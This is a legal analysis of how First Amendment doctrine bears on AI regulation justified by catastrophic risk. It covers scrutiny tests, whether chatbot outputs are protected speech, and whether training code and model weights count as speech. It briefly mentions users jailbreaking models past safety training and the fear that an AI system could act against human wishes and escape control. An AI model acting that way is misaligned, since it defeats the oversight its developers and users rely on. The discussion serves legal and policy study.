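# The First Amendment and Catastrophic-Risk Arguments for Regulating Advanced AI

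## What must the government show before it may restrict speech?

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Over more than eighty years, the Supreme Court has developed tests from that phrase for when a government may restrict what people say, publish or read. These tests have begun to matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because lawmakers and researchers increasingly defend AI laws with a catastrophic-risk argument, which holds that a law is justified because advanced AI could cause mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. Chatbots take in and produce text, and their developers publish papers, code and sometimes the systems themselves, so a law written to prevent a disaster can also restrict speech. The government then has to defend the law with reasons and evidence that an ordinary safety law would not need.

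The First Amendment limits governments, not private companies. Its text mentions only Congress, but the Fourteenth Amendment extends it to the states, and courts apply it to city ordinances, agency rules and individual prosecutions as well as statutes. An AI company that trains its chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents violates nobody's First Amendment rights, but a state law requiring the same refusals would raise a constitutional question. Officials cannot avoid that question by pressuring a company in private. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let a suit proceed against a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed financial firms to stop doing business with the gun-rights group because of its advocacy.

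### The questions a court asks

The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress, lays out the usual sequence of questions but warns that their number and order can vary from case to case.

A court first decides whether the First Amendment applies to the activity at all. It applies to spoken and written words, photographs, films and video games, and to creating and distributing them. It also applies to some conduct that people use to send a message, such as burning a flag in protest. Most other conduct falls outside it, which gives governments a reason to describe their laws as regulations of conduct. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and a counsellor who only talked with her clients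 sued. The state argued that it was regulating a treatment, but the justices disagreed by eight votes to one. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the "First Amendment is no word game" and that the test is whether the law in fact regulates speech in the case at hand.

First Amendment coverage can also rest on the audience's rights. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, doubts that an AI system has any more constitutional rights than a toaster, but points out that restricting its output may violate the rights of the people who would read it. Lawyers call this interest in receiving information, whatever its source, the listener's right.

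Next, a court asks whether the speech belongs to one of the few categories the First Amendment does not protect. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court named obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. Other decisions add child pornography and "fighting words", meaning face-to-face insults likely to start a fight. Incitement is a narrow category, because under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the government may punish advocacy only if the speaker intends it to produce imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so. As Sunstein notes, speech in these categories stays unprotected when a machine produces it. A law against AI-generated fraud may therefore raise no constitutional problem.

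No general category of unprotected speech covers dangerous information. This includes what lawyers call crime-facilitating speech, which is information that helps someone commit a crime, whether or not the speaker urges it. Adding such a category would be difficult because the government would have to show a long tradition of restricting that kind of speech. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court found Colorado's evidence of such a tradition too thin, partly because the first state bill to license counsellors dated only from 1976.

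If the speech is protected, the court asks whether the law applies because of what someone says (content-based) or regardless of what anyone says (content-neutral). A limit on the volume of concerts in a park is content-neutral, while a ban on protest songs there is content-based. A ban on songs that criticise the mayor also discriminates by viewpoint, which courts almost never allow. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, argues that most current AI proposals are content-based and would fail for that reason. However, his examples, which are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, are not based on a fear of catastrophe.

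The answers so far determine how closely the court will examine the law.

| Test | Usual trigger | What the law needs in order to survive | Who must persuade the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A content-based law on protected speech | A compelling interest, pursued by the least speech-restrictive means | The government |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A content-neutral law, or one that burdens protected speech only incidentally; most limits on advertising | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary | The government |
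| Rational-basis review | A law on ordinary conduct, or on unprotected speech alone | Any conceivable set of facts that would make the law reasonable | In effect, the challenger |

The history of *Paxton* shows how much the choice of test matters. Three courts applied three different tests to the same Texas law, which was meant to protect children by requiring pornographic websites to check that their visitors were adults. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and let the law stand. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which did not require Texas to choose the least restrictive method, and upheld the law.

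Both of the stricter tests require the government to bring evidence. Preventing terrorism or war will nearly always count as a compelling interest, since courts accept national security as one, but an interest that is important in the abstract may not be enough. According to the Congressional Research Service, judges have said that the harm must be "real" and "not merely conjectural", and that a government restricting speech as a precaution must show a serious problem and a measure that will materially help to solve it. This is hard to show for a danger that has not yet produced a disaster. The burden shifts in one common situation, when a company asks a court to strike down a whole statute rather than stop one application of it. The company then generally has to prove that the statute's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

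A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before it occurs rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts distrust prior restraints more than penalties because prior restraints resemble the English licensing laws of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, under which officials decided what could be printed. Not every licensing rule is a form of censorship, however, and governments may license many businesses and professions for health and safety.

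The government can also compel speech by imposing a legal duty to say something, including a duty to publish information. Courts usually treat such duties as seriously as bans, but they are more lenient when a business must disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own products. Such a disclosure rule need only be reasonably related to preventing deception (some courts accept other aims too) and must not be unduly burdensome.

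### The catastrophic-risk argument and the measures it supports

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Meta's leaders did not sign. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in the *New York Times*, reported that more than 350 people in the field had signed.

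The one-sentence statement gave regulators a purpose of the greatest possible weight, preventing extinction, but it proposed no law and did not describe how extinction might come about. Legal scholars soon asked whether the Constitution would let regulators act on that purpose. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment* (Kogan, 2025) starts from the statement.

Warnings of "extinction" from AI express two different fears. The first is misuse, in which people use AI to do mass harm. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib 2024) cites research in which AI systems invented new chemical weapons and helped people who could not program to break into computers. Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, expects later models to be able to help make new pandemic viruses. The second fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human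 wishes and cannot be stopped. This fear concerns systems that make and carry out long-term plans and could do catastrophic harm without any human telling them to.

In many misuse cases, the danger comes from information a person reads, so a law against it looks like a law about information. A system that escapes human control does damage by acting, which looks more like conduct. But people who fear loss of control often want governments to intervene much earlier, while a system is still being trained or its methods exist only in research papers, which are plainly speech.

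Proponents of regulating AI to prevent catastrophe want governments to act before a disaster happens. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) observe that the United States has usually regulated after an accident. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, was created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that with an AI system more capable than people, there may be no second chance. That is a sensible reason to legislate early, but doing so leaves the government with less evidence to show a court.

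Advocates use the argument to support at least six kinds of measure, and the First Amendment bears on each of them differently.

- **Bans on development** forbid anyone to build systems above some level of capability. The main dispute is over coverage, since building a machine is not obviously speech.
- **Limits on outputs** forbid AI systems to produce certain material, such as weapon designs. Salib thinks effective safety laws cannot do without them. They look content-based on their face.
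- **Secrecy for research** lets the government classify findings, as it does with nuclear weapons research, and punish people who publish them.
- **Approval before release** makes a developer satisfy a regulator first, as the makers of drugs and aircraft must. Mark and Scher would require permission to train a model, to publish it or to sell access to it. The resemblance to a prior restraint is the difficulty.
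- **Compelled disclosure** requires developers to publish safety plans or test results, or to report accidents.
- **Sanctions on a particular company** penalise one named developer, for instance by shutting it out of government contracts, on the ground that its systems are dangerous. A court may have to decide whether officials acted on the danger or wanted to punish the company for something it said.

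### An invented statute

Suppose Congress barred anyone from releasing an AI model that materially helps a user make a biological weapon. This is about as sympathetic as a law based on catastrophic risk could be, but it would still raise hard First Amendment questions.

Whether the First Amendment covers the release depends on how a court classifies what the developer is releasing. Congress would call it a hazardous tool. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. There can be trillions of them, and no human reads them as text. Mark and Scher expect courts to deny First Amendment protection to weights but grant it to the algorithms that people write to train them. The developer would reply that a model becomes illegal under this statute only because of the content of its answers to users, and would cite *Chiles*, where a therapist's words did not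 become conduct because Colorado called them treatment. A court that accepted the government's description would apply rational-basis review, and the statute would almost certainly survive.

If a court took the developer's side, the categories of unprotected speech would give the government little help. Incitement fits badly because a model can explain how to make a virus spread more easily without urging anyone to do it. Speech integral to criminal conduct fits better, because making a biological weapon is a crime. The Supreme Court described that category in *Chiles* as speech with a close causal connection to a separately unlawful act, and gave offers to sell contraband as an example. But this statute applies as soon as the model is released, before any user has planned a crime, and many of the people who ask the model about viruses will be students, doctors or vaccine researchers.

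Is the law content-based? A model that can teach baking is legal under it and a model that can teach weapons-grade virology is not, which suggests that it is. The government's best answer is that it objects to a capability and has no interest in any message. *Chiles* offers some support here too: an ordinance against outdoor fires needs no strict scrutiny even when it stops a protester from burning a flag. But *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) makes the answer hard to sustain. A federal law against "material support" for terrorist groups, which mostly restricts conduct, threatened people who wanted to teach such groups how to settle disputes peacefully. The justices treated it as a content-based restriction, because the support in question consisted of teaching. (The government won the case all the same.)

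Under strict scrutiny, nobody would dispute that preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest, so the argument would be about evidence and alternatives. "Materially helps" has no stated baseline. Textbooks and search engines also help, so a judge might want trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. The wording could also be too vague to tell a developer what the law forbids. The government would then have to explain why milder measures would fail, such as filters on the model's answers or checks on who orders synthetic DNA. It has a good reply about filters when anyone can download the model's weights, since users can strip the filters out, but a weaker one when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. These alternatives would matter much less under intermediate scrutiny.

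As written, the statute punishes a developer after release. If Congress also required an agency certificate before release, the developer could challenge that requirement as a prior restraint. A duty to publish the results of biological tests would be subject to the rules on compelled speech.

Some scholars, including Kogan, think the First Amendment blocks most laws justified by the risk of extinction, because these laws restrict protected speech to prevent a speculative harm. Others, including Salib, think it places few limits on such laws, because an AI system's output is not anyone's protected speech.

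## Are the outputs of an AI system protected speech?

If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, a law that forbids it to explain how to make nerve gas will face strict scrutiny, or perhaps the incitement test. If they are not, a court will require much less justification, and most safety rules about what a model may write would probably survive. The answer therefore affects a safety rule's chances before a court hears any evidence about how dangerous AI is.

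In 2024, Sunstein called it an unanswered question whether the First Amendment protects people who want to read something from an AI. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, describes one camp of scholars that bases protection on users' rights to receive information and to create their own speech, and another that would not recognise such protection.

### Salib's case against full protection

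Salib insists on limits on outputs because of how developers build large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Programmers write ordinary software rule by rule, but a large language model learns its own rules from a vast body of text, and nobody can read those rules well enough to predict what the model will write. A legislature therefore cannot simply order developers to write safe code or to choose training data that guarantees a safe model, but it can make them test what a trained model produces and attach consequences to dangerous answers.

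Salib also thinks regulators need a margin for error, which strict scrutiny might not allow. Users regularly find prompts that get around a model's safety training, which is called jailbreaking. A model that gives mildly dangerous help in testing may give much more dangerous help after release, so he would let the law respond to mildly dangerous answers too.

Whose speech, then, could a chatbot's answer be? Salib considers four candidates and rejects them all.

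An AI system itself has no constitutional rights. Most human beings have none either, since the Constitution does not give free speech rights to foreigners abroad. American courts have also not extended constitutional rights to animals. In *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), a federal appeals court declined to recognize such rights for a "talking" cat.

The people who made the AI have rights, but Salib argues that they are not communicating through its outputs. A video game designer may build a game to express an idea, which is why the Supreme Court protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The makers of a language model want a system that can produce almost any content. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably had no message. Developers do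 shape a model's answers, for instance by having people rate them and training the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Salib compares this to raising a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind and the girl later says she loves her aunt, the mother is not speaking and may not share the feeling.

Users do not write the answers either, just as someone who asks a friend for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo has not written the haiku. If she posts it online, she adopts it as her own speech. But the safety laws Salib has in mind would stop a model from generating certain text, and they need not stop anyone from publishing text already received.

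The remaining possible speaker is the company. Salib reads the Supreme Court's decisions as giving corporations speech rights only so that people do not lose theirs by forming a company. On that reading, if no person is speaking through the model, the company does not count as a speaker either.

Despite the title of his article, Salib accepts two weaker First Amendment protections for AI outputs. The first covers people's interest in hearing a speaker who has no rights, which he thinks the government can override for any "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason. The second covers people's use of AI as a tool for their own speech, much as they use loudspeakers, and laws about such tools face intermediate scrutiny. So he disagrees with the other camp mostly about how much the government must prove.

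Other sceptics deny that the outputs are speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls listeners' rights perhaps the most compelling argument for protection, but rejects the idea that having a listener is enough, since the crash of a falling tree isn't speech just because someone hears it. On this view, someone must have intended to communicate, though a person who uses a model to amplify their own message is still protected. Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik, whom Salib answers at length, go further and argue that a model's outputs contain no ideas because it merely produces text resembling its training data.

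Salib thinks that claim underrates the models, because they can solve problems absent from their training data. He adds that a reader can learn from a chatbot's political argument or scientific hypothesis even if the machine meant nothing by it. The disagreement about intention matters a great deal in court, because if an output needs a human intention behind it to count as speech, the argument from readers' rights fails at the outset.

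### The argument from readers

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, agree with Salib that current AI programs have no rights and no self to express. They are less sure than he is about whether outputs are the makers' speech. They compare an AI company that tries to produce reliable answers to a publisher who founds a newspaper to produce reliable reporting. But they worry that this comparison "may prove too much", because companies make many decisions that influence their speech, such as whom to hire, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of them. They conclude that the makers' claim is hard to resolve and may not need to be resolved. Salib lists them among the scholars who treat outputs as the makers' speech in many common cases, which overstates their confidence.

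Volokh and colleagues base their argument mainly on the interests of readers. The Supreme Court has protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely because of their value to audiences. Courts say that dead people have no constitutional rights, yet a ban on reading Machiavelli would plainly raise a First Amendment problem. If a text can deserve protection when its author has no rights, Volokh and colleagues see no reason to exclude text produced by a machine.

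*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is the best precedent for protecting AI outputs on the basis of their recipients' rights. A federal law let the Post Office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont objected to having to request his copy of the *Peking Review*. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it violated the addressee's First Amendment rights, so it did not need to decide whether a foreign government had such rights.

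Salib reads *Lamont* as a privacy case, in which the government was forcing dissidents to identify themselves. That was surely part of what was wrong with the law, but the Court spoke of the addressee's First Amendment rights, which fits the other side's reading better. Still, people wrote the *Peking Review*, and the law singled out one political outlook, so it does not follow that a reader has an equally strong claim to machine-written text about chemistry.

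Volokh and colleagues argue that users are speakers too, since people draft, edit and research with AI before publishing something of their own. Several federal appeals courts have protected the filming of police officers in public, even though a camera is not a speaker, because people can later use the footage in their own speech. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) similarly warns that denying protection would "excise human agency" from this new kind of communication. Salib also treats AI as a tool for speakers, but would give the tool only intermediate protection.

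Both sides cite *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) on how strong a right to listen is when the speaker has no rights. The government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. Mandel could not invoke the First Amendment from Belgium, but the Supreme Court agreed that the refusal affected the academics' First Amendment rights. It still ruled for the government because officials had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. Salib takes this to be the ordinary test when only listeners' rights are at stake. Sunstein thinks the government won because countries have unusually wide discretion over which foreigners to admit.

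Salib replies with two cases. The government lost *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case about communism. Salib thinks the result was different because Harry Bridges, a union organiser, already lived in the United States and so had speech rights of his own. *Pell v. Procunier* (1974) did not involve immigration. California barred journalists from face-to-face interviews with prisoners of their choice, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule without requiring the state to show a compelling interest.

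These replies do not fully answer Sunstein's point. Bridges had speech rights, but he was already in the country, so his case did not test the power to refuse entry. *Pell* arose in a prison, where judges also tend to defer to officials. *Lamont* concerned ordinary mail, and the listener won. Courts might still settle on an intermediate test for AI outputs, but applying the rule for visas to everything Americans read on a chatbot would be a large step.

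In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) bases the argument for readers' rights on a longer line of Supreme Court decisions. One of them, *Smith v. California* (1959), counters the objection that people have a right to read only what remains after the government has regulated the AI companies. The Court refused to let Los Angeles punish a bookseller for an obscene book without regard to whether he knew what was in it. A bookseller facing that risk would stock fewer books, and his customers would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold expects an AI company that faces penalties for vaguely defined outputs to withhold lawful outputs in the same way.

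### Editorial control, *Moody* and *Garcia*

Barthold also defends AI companies' own speech rights, about which Volokh and colleagues are more cautious. An AI company chooses its training data, sets goals for the model's behaviour and decides what the model should refuse to do. Barthold calls these editorial choices, like those of a newspaper.

Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media companies could moderate their users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back without finally deciding whether the laws were constitutional, because the lower courts had not properly examined the laws' full range of applications. To guide those courts, a majority explained that a platform engages in protected expression when it decides which posts to rank, label or remove in its feed. Barthold acknowledges in a footnote that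 this explanation was not strictly necessary to the ruling.

Justice Barrett joined in sending the cases back, but in a separate opinion she questioned whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform uses a language model to decide which posts are "hateful" and remove them. She left the question open. Her example involved a machine that sorts other people's words, but the doubt is at least as serious for one that writes its own text.

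Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, took up that doubt in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025). A teenager had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, and his mother sued the company behind it, Character.AI. The company asked Conway to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. She refused because, in her view, it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." Drawing on Justice Barrett's opinion, she looked for a human expressive choice behind the chatbot's words and was not persuaded that there was one.

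The ruling was narrower than that line suggests. On a motion to dismiss, a court decides only whether a lawsuit can go ahead, before the two sides have gathered and tested their evidence. Judge Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the company free to raise the argument again later. She also accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she doubted whether there was any speech for them to receive. Volokh and colleagues disagree on the same point with those who say speech requires intention. One trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and the case later settled, so no higher court will decide the question in this case.

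Barthold thinks the ruling is plainly wrong and complains that judges have treated Justice Barrett's questions as answers. Besides *Garcia*, he cites two other 2025 decisions, one by a federal appeals court in *NetChoice v. Bonta* and one by a North Carolina court in a case against TikTok. Both concerned social media, so neither settles whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech, but they suggest that some judges will look for a human decision before protecting what an algorithm produces.

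Barthold cites *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) against such a requirement. The organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade admitted almost everyone without editing their messages, and the Supreme Court still protected the parade as the organisers' expression. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, yet nobody doubts that his paintings are expression. Barthold considers it enough that people made some choice in the process and that the result is expressive. He also notes that when Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and a multi-ethnic set of Founding Fathers in early 2024, the public blamed Google, and Google changed the system.

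The Google episode is a problem for Salib's argument because it shows that a company can push a model's outputs towards a point of view and that people will hold the company responsible for it. It is weaker evidence about the billions of answers that nobody at the company has foreseen. The precedents are also imperfect matches, since the parade organisers and the platforms in *Moody* were arranging messages that other people had composed. Volokh and colleagues hesitated because, if any human choice were enough to make a machine's output its maker's speech, the maker of almost any machine that produces words could claim to be speaking through it. The makers' claim looks strongest for a model that someone has deliberately built to express a particular outlook.

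### Two laws to test the theories

Sunstein considers a law forbidding AI systems to say anything negative about the president, and Volokh and colleagues consider a similar ban on criticism of the government. They think such a law would be plainly unconstitutional because it discriminates by viewpoint and deprives readers of political argument. Sunstein calls the alternative, letting the government regulate AI speech however it likes, "abhorrent". His conclusion does not depend on the rights of the AI's makers. He remarks that if the government silenced Frankenstein's monster, it would probably not violate Dr Frankenstein's rights, but people who wanted to hear the monster could still complain.

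Under Salib's theory, it is less clear that this law would be unconstitutional. The government won in *Kleindienst* even though the statute singled out advocates of communism. If courts require only a legitimate reason, officials could say that hostile chatbots endanger national security. When Salib discusses bans on bigoted outputs, he doubts that the government could suppress a viewpoint merely because it is odious, and he allows that *Kleindienst* may have been exceptional in upholding a viewpoint-based rule. The answer is clearer under his other model, which treats AI as a tool for speech. A ban on criticism would fail intermediate scrutiny because its whole purpose is to suppress expression.

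Salib thinks a law against producing designs for chemical or biological weapons would easily survive under either of his models, because it serves an obviously legitimate purpose and has nothing to do with politics. He compares it with *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on where adult cinemas could operate because the city aimed to prevent crime, not to suppress the films. The comparison is imperfect, since the city was worried about crime around the cinemas, whereas a weapon design is dangerous because a reader can understand and use it. A law against such designs is closer to the one in *Humanitarian Law Project*, where the support for terrorist groups consisted of teaching.

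If outputs are fully protected, the weapons law faces strict scrutiny. Salib himself thinks a law confined to the most dangerous outputs might survive it, and Volokh and colleagues leave room for slightly more restrictions on AI speech in certain situations. The safety margin is the part most vulnerable to challenge, because it penalizes answers that are not very dangerous in themselves but show that users could jailbreak the model. Barthold describes a developer's decision to keep its model from helping to build illegal weapons as an editorial choice. A law that required the same refusal would take that choice away, so on his theory the government would have to justify the law.

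A court could avoid both bad results by treating the two laws differently. It could apply the near-absolute rule against viewpoint discrimination to AI outputs, because such discrimination harms readers, and apply a more forgiving test to rules about dangerous technical content. Salib's second thoughts about *Kleindienst* lend this approach some support. But the Supreme Court usually applies strict scrutiny to content-based laws even when they favour no viewpoint, and Sunstein expects the same approach to apply to AI.

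### Would protection block regulation in general?

Opponents of protection also worry about the power it would give companies. AI is spreading into banking, medicine, hiring and many other fields, and nearly everything a language model does takes the form of output. If all of that output is protected speech, companies could use the First Amendment to fight laws that have little to do with censorship, which would threaten privacy and consumer protection law. A company might even claim a right to collect people's personal data, arguing that it needs the data to produce its speech.

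Those who think AI output is protected reply that speech has never been exempt from law. Volokh (2024) writes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that AI output is probably protected much as human writing is, with the same exceptions. Sunstein expects that courts would uphold a rule requiring language models to comply with general privacy law. He also considers a flat ban on certain kinds of AI, or a pause, to be content-neutral, so it would not face strict scrutiny. Barthold accepts that governments may regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, and may forbid it to discriminate in hiring.

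That answer is good for laws that leave the content of outputs alone, but weaker for the safety laws Salib wants, which regulate content by design. Barthold rejects the usual ways of describing such laws as regulating something other than content. He says that films and books are also products, and that a legal "duty of care" over what a chatbot says is really a duty to censor. He also gives little weight to the danger these laws address. He discusses the possibility that a superhuman AI might want to harm people in a single footnote, where he calls it too speculative to know what to do with.

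Some outputs, however, have no human reader. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, may send commands to a bank's computers or write and run code that breaks into a power station. The argument from listeners is weak here because nobody is trying to learn anything from the commands. Sunstein's version requires people to be "relevantly engaged" with the AI. Barthold concedes that agents could one day be so far removed from human input that no one's editorial rights are involved, although he would still claim a right to watch their communications with one another. Laws against what a runaway system does may therefore be easier to defend than laws against what a chatbot tells a would-be poisoner, even if courts fully protect chatbot answers.

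## Is building or sharing an AI model speech or conduct?

A law meant to prevent an AI catastrophe can apply before a model answers anyone, either while a company is building the model or when it shares the finished model with others. Whether the First Amendment covers these activities depends largely on which of four things the law regulates.

To train a frontier model, a developer runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Programmers write the code that carries out the training and operates the finished model, and other programmers can read that code. Training produces the model weights, a file that anyone with suitable computers can copy, run and alter. People can also use a running model without holding its weights, as ChatGPT's users do when they type a question and OpenAI's computers send back an answer.

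A ban on posting weights online would not affect those users, and a ban on large new training runs would leave every existing model in service. A statute that simply regulates "AI models" may impose either ban or both, and a court would have to determine which before choosing a First Amendment test.

### The test for conduct that also expresses something

In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. Federal law made it a crime to destroy a draft card knowingly, and O'Brien argued that burning his was speech. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). The justices were willing to assume that he had communicated something, but they refused to treat all conduct as speech whenever a person means to express an idea by it. A law that restricts a mixture of speech and conduct is valid if it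 meets four conditions:

- the government has the constitutional power to make the law;
- the law furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression;
- the law restricts expression no more than is essential to further the interest.

The draft-card law met all four. The cards helped officials run the draft, and a man who burned his card in private would have broken the law just as O'Brien did. The third condition often decides a case. Texas failed it in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), a flag-burning prosecution, because the state wanted to protect what the flag stood for. The *O'Brien* test is a form of intermediate scrutiny. Later decisions made the fourth condition easier to meet than it sounds, since the government need not choose the least restrictive method.

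Conduct with no expressive side does not receive even this much protection. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem, although closing the shop would also stop it from selling books. The Court made an exception for laws that single out people engaged in expression. Minnesota's special tax on paper and ink, which fell mostly on a few large newspapers, was such a law, and the Court struck it down in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983).

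A limit on training runs looks more like *Arcara*. Chips multiplying numbers in a data centre communicate nothing, and companies do not use the act of training to make a point. An AI company would reply that computing power is to a language model what ink is to a newspaper. That reply would be fairly strong against a limit that applied only to chatbots, but weaker against a limit on all very large training runs, which would also stop a developer from training a model to control robots or design proteins.

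A court that doubts a training run is speech might avoid settling the point by following the Supreme Court's approach in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). That case concerned a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut out of the United States. The justices were unsure whether such a law directly regulated expression, but they assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

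### What the encryption cases decided

Code written by people is harder to classify, because programmers read one another's code and learn from it. American courts first considered the question at length in the 1990s, when the federal government restricted the export of strong encryption software and treated posting it online as export.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He needed the State Department's permission to share it, and the department refused permission for both the program and the academic paper that described it. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that Bernstein sued, and a federal trial court ruled that both the paper and the program were speech. The program was in source code, the form that programmers write and read,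 but the court suggested that object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, was protected language as well.

In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit also ruled for Bernstein, on narrower grounds. The judges compared source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. The government argued that it cared only about what the program did, but the judges answered that people write source code partly for other people to analyse. They expressly gave no opinion on object code. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government let Bernstein post his work before those judges ruled. The withdrawn opinion is the best-known one on whether code is speech. It has no legal force, although other courts have cited it and adopted much of its reasoning.

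*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has legal force in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law, but federal export rules restricted such postings. The appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It did not strike down the export rules. Instead, it called for intermediate scrutiny, said that national security could outweigh the interest in sharing code, and sent the case back to the trial court.

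In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a computer program was speech but still upheld an order barring Eric Corley from posting it. Corley ran a hacker magazine whose website had offered the program, which unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The judges reasoned that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs and only incidentally affected the information it conveyed to programmers.

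Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks people read far too much into these cases. In his view, they establish that something can be speech even though it is code, but they don't settle whether a particular law restricts the expressive side of a particular piece of code. He borrows an objection that the legal scholar Orin Kerr made to *Junger*. The most efficient way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the padlock and let them take it apart. If conveying information about itself were enough to make something speech, padlocks would be speech, and so would robbing a bank, since a robbery shows others how to commit one.

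A programmer who publishes the source code for a new training method is doing much the same thing that Bernstein and Junger wanted to do, so a court would probably hold that the First Amendment applies. If the government was worried about what the code could make a computer do, the court would then probably use intermediate scrutiny. *Corley* suggests that the government can win under that test even when the danger is only that people will copy films.

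### Are weights more like a book or a machine?

Programmers do not write a language model's weights, and even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing from looking at them without running the model or analysing it with other software. In Rozenshtein's view, this places weights well outside the reasoning of *Bernstein*. People rarely use weights to communicate with each other, and instead load them into a computer, which uses them to process whatever the user types. Weights therefore resemble object code, which courts since the trial judge's ruling in *Bernstein* have generally been reluctant to call speech.

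Rozenshtein was answering a public comment that the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla had organised in 2024. The signatories, who included prominent computer scientists and lawyers, warned the Commerce Department that export controls on model weights might violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific dialogue. One could defend their position by arguing that weights are scientific data even though they are hard to read, like the raw output of a seismograph. Rozenshtein replies that people use seismograph readings to describe the world but mostly use weights to make a machine do something.

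Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also classify sharing weights as conduct. They note that security researchers treat weights as valuable operational assets that thieves may want to steal. They distinguish a chatbot's answers from the weights that make those answers possible, so someone can accept the view of Volokh and colleagues that readers have a right to receive the answers without concluding that everybody may post weights online.

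Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues the opposite. He separates the algorithms in an AI system, which tell a computer what to do, from the weights, which are data. Courts have long given governments more room to restrict instructions, including instructions for evading tax or making illegal drugs, so he would generally apply the *O'Brien* test to algorithms. But the weights of a language model encode the statistical patterns of an enormous collection of writing. Each piece of that writing was somebody's speech, and engineers carefully judged what to include and how much influence each kind of text should have. *Moody* protects a company that presents a curated compilation of other people's speech, even if it curates with algorithms. Paradis concludes that a language model deserves at least as much protection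 as the speech that went into it, taken together.

He does not think it matters that the weights are unreadable, since the etchings on a CD and the pulses in a fibre-optic cable are unreadable too. Instrumental music contains no statement that could be put into words, yet the First Amendment fully protects it. He adds that the choice of training text can carry a point of view. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's.

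Mark and Scher expect nearly the opposite result, with courts protecting the algorithms but not the weights. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to a safety law that targets a language model's size or release, but would leave more room for laws that forbid an AI system to produce instructions for making drugs.

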